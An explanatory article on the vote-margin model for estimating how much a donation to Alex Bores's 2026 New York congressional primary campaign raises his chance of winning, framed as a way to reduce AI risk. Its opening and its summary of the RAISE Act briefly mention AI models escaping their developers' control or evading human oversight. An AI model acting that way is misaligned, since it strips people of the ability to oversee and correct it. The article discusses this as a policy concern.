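# Donations to congressional campaigns as a way to reduce AI risk: the vote-margin model of their cost-effectiveness

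## How could a donation to a congressional campaign reduce AI risk?

Some people who donate to reduce the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) give part of the money to candidates for the US Congress. They worry that the most advanced AI systems could cause catastrophic harm, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon or by escaping the control of the company that made them. Many worry most about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of an equally lasting loss of humanity's prospects. They hope that the right members of Congress would make the companies that build these systems take more care.

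New York and California have in effect been setting the safety rules for the leading US developers while Congress struggles to agree on federal ones, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). Those state rules may not last, because President Trump has directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that hinder a "minimally burdensome" national standard and has called for federal law to override them. The two states' laws could be prime targets, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A sympathetic member of Congress could therefore help by working for a national safety law, or by opposing a law that cancels the state rules and puts little in their place.

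Whether a donation is a sensible way to get such a member elected depends on how much it raises the candidate's chance of winning. The vote-margin model is one way to estimate this, using the chance of a close result and the cost of gaining a vote. The donor then multiplies the estimate by the value of the win.

### The causal chain

Between the gift and any reduction in risk lie several steps. In order, the stages are:

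1. Donation. A donor gives money to a candidate's campaign.
2. Campaign spending. The campaign buys something that it could not otherwise have afforded, such as advertising or staff.
3. Votes. The spending persuades some people to switch to the candidate, or brings out supporters who would have stayed at home.
4. A win. The extra votes change the result. This happens only if the race is very close without them.
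5. Influence in Congress. The new member sponsors bills, amends other members' bills and bargains over the budget.
6. Law or funding. Congress passes a rule, or pays for research, that it would not have passed or paid for with someone else in the seat.
7. Lower risk. Developers behave differently, or researchers find better safeguards, and a catastrophe becomes less likely.

Any of these steps can fail. The campaign may spend the money on people who have already made up their minds. The candidate may win or lose by ten points, in which case the donation made no difference to the result. A new member is one of 435 in the House of Representatives, and a bill also needs to pass the Senate and, in nearly all cases, get the president's signature. A law that passes may still be weak or address the wrong danger.

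The vote-margin model covers the first four stages, from the donation to the win. These can be estimated statistically, using data from thousands of past elections and experiments on how campaigning affects votes. The remaining stages, from influence in Congress to lower risk, need a separate estimate, which relies far more on judgement because nobody can rerun a session of Congress with a different member in one seat. The donor multiplies the two estimates together, so overstating either one tenfold overstates the value of the donation tenfold.

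### Expected value, and why only the difference counts

A single donation almost never decides an election. The case for giving is therefore a case about expected value: the size of each possible gain multiplied by its probability, added up over all the possibilities. For a political gift the calculation is

expected value = (chance of winning with the gift − chance without it) × value of the win.

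As an invented example, suppose that a hundred people each give $3,500 to a candidate, and that the total of $350,000 raises the candidate's chance of winning from 30% to 31%. Suppose also that a win would bring the public a benefit worth $50 million. Together, the gifts have an expected value of 1% of $50 million, or $500,000. Each gift accounts for one basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point) of the increase and $5,000 of the expected value, which is more than the $3,500 it cost.

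The calculation excludes the 30% chance that the candidate already had. A donor who multiplied the $50 million by the full 31% would credit the gifts with $15.5 million, thirty-one times too much. The relevant measure is the marginal effect, the effect of the next dollar, rather than the average effect of all the dollars the campaign has raised so far.

The value of the win also depends on what the rival would have done in office. If the rival would have delivered $20 million of the same benefit, the win adds only $30 million, and the hundred gifts are worth $300,000, less than the $350,000 they cost. If other donors would have made up the shortfall, the gift adds nothing. A donor who finds a gain still has to ask whether $3,500 would do more good elsewhere.

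In this example, the cost per percentage point, meaning the donation needed to add one percentage point to a candidate's chance of winning, is $350,000. A donation of that size would not change the outcome in about 99 out of 100 such races, so all of its expected value comes from the remaining one.

### Primaries, safe seats and open seats

House elections usually have two rounds. In the primaries, voters choose each party's nominee, and in the November general election, the nominees compete for the seat. States set their own rules for primaries. In New York, only registered members of a party may vote in its primary, and the candidate with the most votes wins, even with well under half of the total.

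Most House districts are safe seats, which means they are so partisan that the winner of one party's primary almost always wins the general election. A donation for the general election there has almost no effect because the result is hardly in doubt, so donors can affect who goes to Congress mainly by giving in the primary. The primary is most likely to be competitive when the seat is open, meaning that its current holder is not running, because sitting members seldom lose their own party's primary.

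New York's 12th district, mainly in Manhattan, was both safe and open in 2026. *How a New York Primary Wound Up at the Center* (Nichols, 2026) described the district as overwhelmingly Democratic, and its long-serving representative, Jerry Nadler, was stepping down. The Democratic candidates included two members of the State Assembly (Alex Bores and Micah Lasher), the lawyer and Trump critic George Conway, the health researcher Nina Schwalbe, and Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy.

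If a donor's candidate loses the primary for a safe seat, the seat goes to another member of the same party, who will probably vote the same way on most questions. The value of winning the primary therefore depends on how differently the two would vote on AI and how much more effort the donor's candidate would put into the issue.

### What a donor may give, and to whom

Federal law lets one person give a candidate up to $3,500 per election in 2025–26, according to *Contribution limits* from the Federal Election Commission (FEC). The primary and the general election count separately, so a donor may give one candidate $7,000 in total, half for each. If the candidate loses the primary, the campaign has 60 days to refund the half meant for the general election or reassign it under the FEC's rules. So in a safe seat, where the primary effectively decides the winner, each donor can put only $3,500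 directly into that contest, although the other $3,500 adds to the fundraising total that the campaign can announce.

The contribution limit is the same for an engineer and a billionaire, and charities may not give to candidates at all. Some donors of moderate means conclude that campaign gifts are a gap larger funders cannot fill. Many do give up to the limit. The news site Transformer reported in *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* that by the end of March 2026, employees of the AI company Anthropic had made 302 campaign donations worth more than $880,000, with a median of exactly $3,500.

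Donors who want to give more can give to a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate its spending with a candidate. Super PACs date from 2010, when the Supreme Court, in *Citizens United v. FEC*, allowed corporations to spend unlimited sums on independent campaigning, and an appeals court, in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, allowed individuals to give unlimited sums to committees that only campaign independently. The FEC's *AO 2010-11* (2010), an advisory opinion for a committee named Commonsense Ten, applied both rulings to let corporations and labour unions give unlimited sums to these committees too.

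A super PAC may openly tell people how to vote. It makes independent expenditures, which USAFacts' *Super PAC definition* describes as spending on messages that expressly urge the election or defeat of a clearly identified candidate. It may not plan these messages with the candidate.

The FEC's *Coordinated communications* sets out a three-part test for whether a message is coordinated with a campaign. Someone other than the campaign must have paid for the message. Its content must be of a listed kind, such as an advertisement that names a House candidate and runs in the district within 90 days of the election. There must also have been contact of a listed kind, such as the candidate asking for the advertisement or helping to choose its audience. A message that meets all three conditions is an in-kind contribution, a gift of goods or services that counts towards the limits as cash does. Super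 PACs may not make contributions of any size to candidates (FEC, *Nonconnected PAC Operations, Part 2*, 2026).

Super PACs and campaigns are not completely separate. A super PAC may use anything a campaign has made public, including on its website. An FEC opinion from March 2024 also lets outside groups coordinate paid canvassing with a campaign without the cost counting as a contribution. Campaign Legal Center (2026), a group that favours stricter campaign finance rules, challenged that opinion in court, arguing that it lets groups conceal millions of dollars of campaign spending.

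A campaign can spend a donation on whatever it needs most, such as staff, events or advertising, while a super PAC has to guess what would help. Brendan Steinhauser, a strategist who has worked for both, told Transformer that candidates want their own campaigns fully funded first and friendly super PACs second. This is his opinion, not a measurement, but it gives a reason to expect a dollar given to a campaign to win more votes than a dollar given to a super PAC. Super PACs have the advantage of scale, and had already directed about $25 million at AI-related races when Transformer made its count. A cost-effectiveness estimate for one kind of donation needs adjustment before it is applied to the other.

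### Alex Bores, the RAISE Act and Eric Neyman's estimate

The best-documented use of the vote-margin model for AI risk concerns Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly and former software engineer. He and state senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act on 19 December 2025, on condition that the legislature later rewrite it. She had first proposed replacing its text almost word for word with that of SB 53, a weaker Californian law. Route Fifty reported in *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) that the sponsors won some concessions. Developers would have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and a new state office would oversee them. But the sponsors lost a provision that would have stopped companies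 from releasing unsafe models. Hochul signed the agreed rewrite on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The rewritten text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It imposes its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a framework that explains in detail how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without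 meaningful human supervision, or a model evading human control. The state attorney general may seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

The Act is thus mainly a disclosure law. It gives donors evidence that Bores would work on AI safety and could get a bill through a legislature. It also shows how much of a bill can be removed between the vote and the final text, which is relevant to the later stages of the chain.

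Bores entered the Democratic primary for New York's 12th district on 20 October 2025, when the Act still awaited the governor's signature. On the same day Eric Neyman, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend), published an estimate of how cost-effective a donation to the campaign would be. Neyman had written about political giving for several years and was writing in a personal capacity. He published the estimate as part of an appeal for donations, in which he urged readers to give, preferably that day, and said he planned to give the full $7,000. But he also published his inputs and reasoning, and asked readers for arguments against donating. He separated the chain's two questions, how much a donation changes the chance of winning and how much good a win would do.

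## How does the model turn dollars into a chance of winning?

A donation changes who wins only if it brings the candidate extra votes and the race is close enough for those votes to reverse the result. The vote-margin model puts a number on each condition and multiplies the two:

change in the chance of winning = (dollars ÷ cost per net vote) × decisive-vote probability.

The part in brackets is the number of net votes the gift buys. A net vote is a one-vote improvement in the candidate's margin, which is the candidate's votes minus those of the strongest rival. A supporter who would otherwise have stayed home adds one net vote, as does a voter who switches from a candidate with no hope of winning. A voter who switches from the strongest rival adds two, because the rival loses a vote and the candidate gains one.

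The cost per net vote is how much the campaign must spend beyond its current level to gain one more net vote. The decisive-vote probability is the chance that one more net vote changes who wins.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a campaign gains one net vote for every $200 it spends, and that each additional net vote has a 1 in 50,000 chance of changing the result. A $2,000 donation then adds ten net votes and raises the chance of winning by 10 in 50,000, or 0.02 percentage points. At that rate, raising the chance by a full percentage point costs $100,000.

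### From a forecast to a decisive vote

Races decided by a single vote are too rare for anyone to observe the decisive-vote probability directly. Forecasters instead derive it from a forecast of the margin, which gives a probability for each possible margin. For example, a forecast might put a 2% chance on the candidate losing by fewer than 1,000 votes. If all the margins in that range are about equally likely, each has a chance of 2% ÷ 1,000, or 1 in 50,000, which is the decisive-vote probability. Statisticians call it the density of the forecast margin at zero, meaning the probability per vote at the point where losing turns into winning.

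In symbols, let M be the margin without the gift, D the dollars given and c the cost per net vote. The gift buys D/c net votes, so it reverses the result when the candidate would otherwise have lost by fewer than D/c votes. If f is the density of M, then

change in the chance of winning = P(−D/c < M < 0) ≈ (D/c) × f(0).

The middle expression is the area under the forecast curve in a thin strip just to the left of zero. The strip is D/c votes wide and about f(0) high, so its area is about f(0) × D/c. Setting this area to 0.01 and solving for D gives the cost per percentage point, 0.01 × c ÷ f(0).

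Most forecasts describe shares of the vote, not numbers of votes. If g is the density of the margin as a share of all votes cast, and N people vote, then f(0) = g(0)/N. An extra vote therefore raises the chance of winning more where fewer people vote, provided that the forecast of the shares is equally uncertain. Gelman, King and Boscardin (1998), in *Estimating the Probability of Events That Have Never Occurred*, used a similar formula to estimate the chance that one vote decides a US presidential election, dividing the density of the forecast at an even split by the number of voters.

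The strip lies entirely on the losing side of zero, because the gift makes no difference if the candidate would have won anyway, even by only 300 votes. A donor who counts every close race, won or lost, therefore overstates the effect about twofold. The forecast also has to account for what everyone else will do. If other donors will give the campaign $2 million, M is the margin with that $2 million but without this gift.

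A donor with access to a forecaster's simulations can estimate this without algebra by shifting the margin slightly and counting the extra wins. Neyman did this in *the value of a vote in the 2024 presidential election* (2024), using figures from the forecaster Nate Silver. Kamala Harris won 47.7% of Silver's 40,000 simulated elections. When Silver added half a point to her margin in Pennsylvania, she won 48.7%, and with a full point she won 49.6%, so the gain was nearly proportional to the shift. A point in Pennsylvania was about 68,000 votes and raised her chance of winning by about two percentage points, so one more vote there raised it by about 1 in 3.4 million.

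### Why a dozen votes count

Neyman assumed that the Bores campaign would pay about $300 for each net vote, so $3,500 would buy about 12 votes. Congressional primaries almost never end with a margin that small, so such a gift can look pointless.

The formula gives a small donation a small effect rather than none. A donation of $300,000 would gain the candidate 1,000 net votes and reverse any loss by fewer than 1,000. A donation that gains 12 net votes would reverse only losses by fewer than 12. Those are about 12/1,000 of the losses the larger donation would reverse, so the smaller donation has about 12/1,000 of the effect.

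This remains true even if no primary in the district ever ends with a margin under 12 votes. Suppose 86 people give $3,500 each, about $300,000 in total, and Bores would have lost by 690 votes without them. Together they reverse the result, although no single gift could have done so. If we add the gifts one at a time, the sixtieth puts Bores ahead. The shortfall could just as easily have been 20 votes or 900, so any of the 86 gifts could have decided the result. On average, each gift accounts for 1/86 of their combined effect.

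Tom Smith, who volunteered for the Bores campaign, made a similar point about credit in *Gears for political races* (2026). A volunteer who wins 100 votes in a race decided by 1,000 still deserves a good part of the credit. By the same reasoning, if the race is decided by one vote, that volunteer has to share the credit with many others. Smith refers readers to Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the people who produced it. The formula uses only how much a gift changes the chance of winning, given what others are likely to do, so a donor deciding whether to give does not need to divide credit.

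The step from 1,000 votes to 12 depends on small margins being about equally likely. We can check this against past elections, using Gelman and colleagues' count of close results in the 20,597 US House elections from 1900 to 1992. The last column below shows how many results would fall within each margin if the number were exactly proportional to the margin, scaled from the count for 1,000 votes.

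| Margin of victory | House elections, 1900–1992 | If exactly proportional |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 votes | 6 | 6 |
| Under 100 votes | 49 | 59 |
| Under 500 votes | 293 | 293 |
| Under 1,000 votes | 585 | 585 |

The fit is good, even though the smallest group contains only six elections. A donor can therefore estimate the chance of losing by under 1,000 votes, for which there is much more evidence, and scale it down to get the chance of a narrower loss.

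A margin of a few votes usually leads to a recount. Ord (2023), in *Casting the Decisive Vote*, argues that recounts leave the answer much the same. With recounts, a vote can help across a wider range of margins, by making the candidate more likely to avoid a recount, secure one or win it, but in each case it raises the chance of victory by less than 100 percentage points.

Some people make the opposite mistake and overvalue a vote because they have heard that the race will be close. Neyman's 2024 post responded to an example of this. The blog *Make Trump Lose Again* had pointed out that fewer than 100,000 votes decided several recent presidential elections, and some readers concluded that one more swing-state vote had a 1 in 100,000 chance of changing the outcome. Neyman replied that there was only a 20–25% chance of another result that close, and that nobody could know in advance which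 states would matter. Only the first objection applies to a congressional primary, since it has a single electorate. If Bores had a 1.6% chance of losing by fewer than 1,000 votes, one more vote had about a 1 in 62,000 chance of being decisive, rather than 1 in 1,000.

### Neyman's October 2025 estimate, line by line

That 1.6% is the figure Neyman used. To reach it, he first made what he called a very naive calculation, as a check on the order of magnitude. He assumed a field of three: Bores, Lasher and the city council member Erik Bottcher. The winner's lead over the runner-up could be anything from 0 to 30 percentage points, with every value equally likely. The chance of a lead under one point was therefore 1/30. In a race that close, Bores had a 2/3 chance of being one of the top two, and then a 1/2 chance of being the loser:

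1/30 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/90, or about 1.1%.

In *Epistemic Spot Check*, Dickens (2025) rebuilt the calculation and accepted these steps. Three candidates were competing for the top two places, which gives the 2/3, and either candidate could win a near-tie, which gives the 1/2. Neyman knew that more candidates might enter, which would make a narrow gap between the top two more likely but make Bores less likely to be one of them. He guessed that the two effects would roughly cancel out.

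Neyman then simulated the race. His best guess was that Lasher would get 35% of the vote, Bores 25% and Bottcher 15%, with the remaining 25% going to minor candidates. He drew random results around those averages, with a spread that seemed right to him, and Bores lost by less than one percentage point in about 1.45% of these simulations. He used this as his main estimate instead of the 1.1%.

Neyman converted points into votes by assuming that 90,000 people would vote, so one percentage point was 900 votes. Dickens checked this and found that about 90,000 people had voted in each of the district's last three primaries, in 2020, 2022 and 2024. But turnout had been only 45,000 in 2018 and 17,000 in 2016, and Dickens could not explain the jump. N is in the denominator, so if turnout had fallen back to 45,000 and nothing else had changed, each vote would have been twice as likely to be decisive,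 and every cost per percentage point in the table below would have halved.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Bores loses by under 1 point | simulation | 1.45% |
| Chance that he loses by under 1,000 votes | 1.45% × 1,000 ÷ 900 | 1.6% |
| Cost of 1,000 net votes | 1,000 × $300 | $300,000 |
| Cost per percentage point, from advertising alone | $300,000 ÷ 1.6 | about $190,000 |
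| After a 10% discount for provoked opposition | $190,000 ÷ 0.9 | about $210,000 |
| If given later in 2025 | $210,000 ÷ 2 | about $105,000 |
| If given on launch day | $210,000 ÷ 2.5 | about $85,000 |

The first four rows are the basic formula. With a decisive-vote probability of 1 in 62,000 and a cost of $300 per net vote, $3,500 raises the chance of winning by 0.019 percentage points. The other rows adjust for things the formula leaves out. The discount makes each dollar 10% less effective, to allow for the risk that a well-funded Bores would provoke a hostile super PAC into spending more. The divisors of 2 and 2.5 reflect Neyman's view that early money also helps a campaign by attracting endorsements. With all the adjustments, $3,500 given on launch day raises the chance of winning by about 0.041 percentage points.

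Neyman's appendix gives about $95,000 and $75,000 as the results of dividing $210,000 by 2 and 2.5, but those are the results for $190,000. The $210,000 figure already includes a discount that the appendix has not yet explained. The appendix then applies the discount to the results and gets $105,000 and $85,000. These final figures are correct because the discount affects them only once and the order of multiplication doesn't matter.

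The early-money and discount adjustments together reduce the cost per percentage point from $190,000 to $85,000, so more than half of the estimated value of a launch-day gift comes from something other than the votes gained through advertising. The simulation, the most technical step, made much less difference. If Neyman had used 1/90 instead of 1.45%, advertising alone would have cost about $243,000 per point instead of $190,000.

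Published bounds on the decisive-vote probability offer a rough check on the 1 in 62,000. Ord derives a minimum from only the number of voters and the underdog's chance of winning, assuming that the forecast of the margin has a single peak. The peak can lie on only one side of zero, so on the other side the probability never falls as the margin approaches zero. The total probability on that side is at least the underdog's chance of winning, which was 20% in Neyman's forecast for Bores. The density at zero is lowest if this 20% is spread evenly across all the margins on that side, from a tie to a landslide of 90,000 votes. So one more net vote has at least a 0.2 ÷ 90,000 chance of being decisive, or 1 in 450,000. (Ord's formula gives double this because it compares voting for a candidate with voting for the opponent, a difference of two net votes.) Ord had two-candidate elections in mind,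 but the argument also works for a margin over the strongest rival.

The chance that one more net vote changes the result also has a practical maximum. Gelman and colleagues doubted that anyone could forecast a real election with a standard error below about 2% of the vote. If they are right, the chance is at most about 1 in 9,000 in an election with 90,000 voters. Neyman's figure of 1 in 62,000 is about seven times the minimum and one seventh of the maximum. These bounds would reveal a gross error, such as the 1 in 1,000 above, but they are too far apart to show whether Neyman's figure is right to within a factor of two or three.

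### Two later estimates

Neyman revised the calculation in *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* (2026), published in April, two months before the primary on 23 June. He estimated that $3,500 would gain Bores about five votes and raise his chance of winning by a little over 0.01 percentage points. In June, shortly before the primary, Smith estimated that the same sum would gain about four votes, and that 250 votes would raise Bores's chance of winning by one percentage point.

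The table applies the formula to these figures. Values the writers did not state are calculated from those they did. The first row leaves out the launch-day multiplier and the discount, so the rows show what the money buys directly.

| Estimate | Cost per net vote | Net votes from $3,500 | Decisive-vote probability | Gain from $3,500 | Cost per percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neyman, October 2025, advertising alone | $300 | 12 | 1 in 62,000 | 0.019 points | $190,000 |
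| Neyman, April 2026 | about $700 | 5 | about 1 in 42,000 | a little over 0.01 points | $300,000–350,000 |
| Smith, June 2026 | about $875 | 4 | 1 in 25,000 | 0.016 points | $220,000 |

A reader of the April update noticed that it did not seem to fit the original estimate, which implied a gain of about 0.04 points from $3,500 on launch day. Neyman responded by listing what had changed:

- The benefit of early money had gone, as he had always expected. There would be no more fundraising reports before the primary, so a gift could no longer help Bores to show strength. This removed the multiplier of 2.5.
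- Votes had become more expensive. Bores had raised more than Neyman had expected and outside groups were spending far more, so the next advertisement would achieve less. Neyman had also become slightly more sceptical about campaign spending in general. Together, these changes cut the value of a donation by a factor of about 2.5.
- The race had stayed close, which raised the chance of a result within 1,000 votes by a factor of about 1.5.

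Together, these changes divide the original value by 2.5 × 2.5 ÷ 1.5, or about 4.2, which takes 0.04 points down to about 0.01.

Over the same six months, Neyman raised his estimate of Bores's chance of winning from 20% to 30%. This does not by itself make a donation more effective, because the formula uses the probability that the vote margin will be close to zero, not the chance of winning. A candidate can become more likely to win without the race becoming closer, though in this case both happened. Forecasts usually become more certain as election day approaches, and if the candidates are still level, a near-tie becomes more likely. Neyman's estimate of the value of a vote in Pennsylvania in 2024 rose in the same way, from 1 in 3.4 million about two months before the election to about 1 in 1 million a week before it.

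Most of the difference between the April and June rows comes from the decisive-vote probability. Smith's cost per vote is a quarter higher than Neyman's, but Smith estimates that each vote is about 1.7 times as likely to be decisive, so a gift raises the chance of winning somewhat more. The rows come from different people as well as different dates, so part of the change may reflect a difference of opinion rather than news about the race. Their estimates for a launch-day gift were close, with Smith's at about 25 votes and Neyman's at about 26 after his multiplier and discount are applied to his initial 12.

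Without the early-money multiplier, the three estimates of the cost per percentage point of the chance of winning are all between $190,000 and $350,000. They are similar partly because the cost of a vote almost tripled between October and June, but this was offset by the chance that a vote would be decisive, which rose about two and a half times. A close race can cause both changes, because it also attracts money, which makes the remaining votes harder to win.

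Smith also applied the rate of 250 votes per percentage point to much larger efforts, estimating that 100 enthusiastic volunteers canvassing full-time for two weeks would win more than 3,000 votes and raise Bores's chance of winning by 13 percentage points. Smith notes that the linear formula works as long as the shift in votes is small compared with the uncertainty in the forecast. A shift of 3,000 votes would turn a wider range of losing margins into wins, and the probability density might not be constant across that range.

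Smith estimated that 250 extra votes would raise Bores's chance of winning by one percentage point. At about that time, prediction markets, where people bet on the outcome, put his chance at 38%. A bell-curve forecast of the vote margin, centred on a loss by 2,900 votes with a standard deviation of 9,500 votes, matches both figures.

| Extra net votes | Gain by the formula | Gain by the bell curve |
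|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.0 points | 1.0 points |
| 3,360 (Smith's hundred volunteers) | 13 points | 14 points |
| 20,000 | 80 points | 58 points |

The formula is inaccurate only when the extra votes would turn a likely defeat into a near-certain win, because beyond that point more votes add almost nothing to the chance of winning. No individual gift comes close to buying that many votes. At Smith's $875 per vote, 20,000 votes would cost $17.5 million, or 5,000 donations of $3,500.

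## How often is a primary close enough for a donation to matter?

To apply the vote-margin model to a new race, a donor needs the race's decisive-vote probability. The donor can estimate it by forecasting the race or by counting how often similar races have been close. For open-seat primaries, the count suggests a probability several times higher than Neyman's forecast. The cost per percentage point is inversely proportional to this probability, so it matters why the two estimates differ.

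### Why voters are not like coin tosses

Suppose 90,000 people vote in a race between two candidates, and each voter independently has the same probability of choosing the first. Most of the random choices cancel out, so the margin has a standard deviation of only about 300 votes, the square root of 90,000. If the probability is exactly 50%, one more net vote has about a 1 in 750 chance of changing the result. If the probability is 51%, the average margin is 1,800 votes, six standard deviations from a tie, and the chance falls to about 1 in 50 billion.

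Nobody can predict a candidate's support that precisely, so the coin-toss model can produce almost any answer. Ord describes two published examples. In 1965, Banzhaf assumed a probability of exactly 50% and found that a vote had roughly a 1 in √n chance of being decisive among n voters. In 2011, Brennan assumed 50.5% and got about 1 in 10²⁶⁵⁹ for a US presidential election. Ord points out that Brennan's assumptions effectively rule out events that have already happened. For example, control of the upper house in the Australian state of Victoria, which had about 2.5 million voters, came down to a single vote in 1985.

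The coin-toss model fails because voters' choices are not independent. A scandal, a debate or an endorsement can push thousands of voters in the same direction. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested the model on presidential results in each state from 1960 to 2000. Under the coin-toss model, the gap between the candidates, in percentage points, would typically be one tenth as large in a state with a hundred times as many voters. On the curve that best fitted the real results, it was about half as large. The model also fitted results from state legislatures, both houses of Congress and European national elections badly.

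Gelman and colleagues then removed the shared movements to test the prediction. They took the presidential vote in each congressional district, subtracted that year's national swing, and randomly grouped the districts into artificial states. The gap shrank as the artificial states got larger, almost exactly as the coin-toss model predicts.

### Using a forecast instead

Good and Mayer published a better method in 1975. They still treated votes as random, but allowed for uncertainty about the probability that a voter backs a given candidate. In the two-candidate example, they would calculate the coin-toss answer for every possible level of support and average the answers, giving more weight to the more likely levels. Only levels very close to 50% contribute to the average. As the number of voters, n, grows, that range narrows and the average falls in proportion to 1/n. The result is the density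 of the forecast at an even split, divided by the number of voters, which is the formula the vote-margin model uses.

Chamberlain and Rothschild derived the same 1/n rule in 1981, but many researchers kept modeling votes as coin tosses. Fischer (1999), in *The Probability of Being Decisive*, complained that they had ignored Good and Mayer's correct formulation and then nearly forgotten it. Fischer wrote that the usual method assumed voters know in advance how many people will vote for each candidate.

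The table compares the two approaches for 90,000 voters. The last column uses a bell-curve forecast in which the margin has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

| Expected split | Coin tosses | Forecast with a 10-point standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 1 in 750 | 1 in 22,600 |
| 50.5–49.5 | 1 in 68,000 | 1 in 22,700 |
| 51–49 | 1 in 50 billion | 1 in 23,000 |
| 52–48 | about 1 in 10³⁴ | 1 in 24,400 |

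With a realistic amount of uncertainty, it hardly matters whether the expected split is 50–50 or 52–48.

*What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (Gelman, Silver and Edlin, 2009) used forecasts in this way a week before the 2008 presidential election. For each state, it multiplied the chance that a candidate would need the state to win the Electoral College by the chance that the state's vote would be tied if so. The resulting chance that one vote would decide the election was about 1 in 10 million for voters in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, and 1 in 60 million for the average American voter. A primary has no Electoral College, so the calculation needs only the chance of a tie.

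The chance of a tie can be far below 1/n, though readers sometimes take 1/n as a minimum. *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (Gelman, 2024) gives California as an example. Some 15 to 20 million Californians vote in a presidential election, but the chance of a tie there is far below 1 in 20 million because one party is so far ahead. The general election in a safe seat is similar. Gelman also says that the probability depends on the forecaster's model, so two people with different information about a race can reasonably disagree.

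### Counting past near-ties

Historical results provide a rough check on the size of forecasts. *The Empirical Frequency of a Pivotal Vote* (Mulligan and Hunter, 2003) counted the votes cast for a candidate who tied or won by a single vote. These made up one in 89,000 votes in congressional elections and one in 15,000 in state legislative elections. One-vote margins were rarer in larger elections, as the forecast formula implies.

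Removing one of these votes would have turned a one-vote win into a tie, or a tie into a loss. Either change counts as half a victory, so the congressional count implies that the probability of a vote being decisive is about 1 in 178,000.

Results within 1,000 votes suggest a higher figure. About 2.8% of House elections from 1900 to 1992 were that close, by Gelman and colleagues' count. The typical leading candidate therefore had about a 1.4% chance of losing by fewer than 1,000 votes, which makes one more net vote decisive about 1 time in 70,000. This figure is probably more reliable, because ties and one-vote wins are so rare that a count of them depends on very few races. Mulligan and Hunter's figure is also an average over votes rather than elections, which gives more weight to large electorates, where near-ties are rarer.

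Neyman's October figure for Bores, 1 in 62,000, is close to this historical average. This is partly a coincidence, since the average includes many general elections in safe seats, and the number of voters in House elections grew a great deal over the century. The forecaster still has to decide which margins are likely in a particular primary.

### Three forecasts for a crowded field

Neyman's first calculation used a uniform distribution of winning margins, which is easy to work with but leaves out what is known about the candidates. In it, Bores had the same chance as any other candidate of finishing in the top two, although Neyman expected him to finish ahead of Bottcher.

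For his main estimate, Neyman used a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about shares that must add up to 100%. It has one positive parameter for each share. Neyman chose 3.5 for Lasher, 2.5 for Bores, 1.5 for Bottcher and 2.5 for all minor candidates combined. Dividing each parameter by their total of 10 gives the vote share he expected, such as 25% for Bores.

The total also controls the uncertainty. If m is a candidate's expected share and A is the total of the parameters, then

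standard deviation of the share = √(m × (1 − m) ÷ (A + 1)).

The standard deviation of Bores's share is √(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 11), or 13 percentage points. Multiplying every parameter by ten would leave his expected share at 25% but cut the standard deviation to about 4 points. Neyman reported that moderate changes to the parameters made little difference.

To simulate one election, a computer draws a random number for each candidate from a gamma distribution, using the candidate's parameter to set its shape. It then divides each number by the sum of all the numbers to get the vote shares. Repeating this thousands of times shows how often Bores narrowly loses. A direct calculation gives a 1.45% chance that he loses by less than one point, which matches Neyman's figure. About 1.2 percentage points of that come from losses to Lasher and the rest from losses to Bottcher.

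The same parameters give Bores about a 29% chance of winning, but Neyman's stated estimate was 20%. He could have reconciled the two by lowering Bores's expected share, which would have made a near-tie less likely. Or he could have kept the expected shares and reduced the uncertainty about them, which would have made a near-tie more likely.

Smith suggests a simpler model that a spreadsheet can run, with a separate bell curve for each candidate's vote total. The user shifts one candidate's curve by the number of votes a donation or volunteer would add, then recalculates that candidate's chance of winning.

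If the curves are independent, this method predicts too many close results, because in a real primary one candidate's gain is often another's loss, which makes the margin between them vary more. The table shows the results of applying all three models to Neyman's October view of the race. The bell curves have the same averages and standard deviations as the Dirichlet distribution.

| Model | Chance that Bores loses by under 1 point | Decisive-vote probability with 90,000 voters |
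|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0 to 30 points | 1.1% | 1 in 81,000 |
| Dirichlet | 1.45% | 1 in 62,000 |
| Independent bell curves | 1.85% | 1 in 49,000 |

The highest of these estimates is about 1.7 times the lowest. The Dirichlet model is the best of the three for this purpose because it uses the forecaster's view of each candidate and makes the vote shares add up to 100%. But the choice of model matters less than how uncertain the forecaster thinks the race is, which changes as election day approaches.

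### Updating on polls and prediction markets

Gelman and colleagues noted in 1998 that a tie is more likely if a forecast gives a candidate 51% of the vote, give or take 2 points, than if it gives 51%, give or take 10. If both forecasts are bell curves, a tie is more than four times as likely under the narrower one. In a lopsided race, a narrower forecast can make a tie less likely. The next table shows the probability that one vote decides a race with 90,000 voters, for different expected leads and levels of uncertainty about them.

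| Standard deviation of the margin | Expected lead: 0 points | Expected lead: 5 points | Expected lead: 15 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 1 in 45,000 | 1 in 47,000 | 1 in 60,000 |
| 10 points | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 26,000 | 1 in 69,000 |
| 5 points | 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 19,000 | 1 in 1 million |

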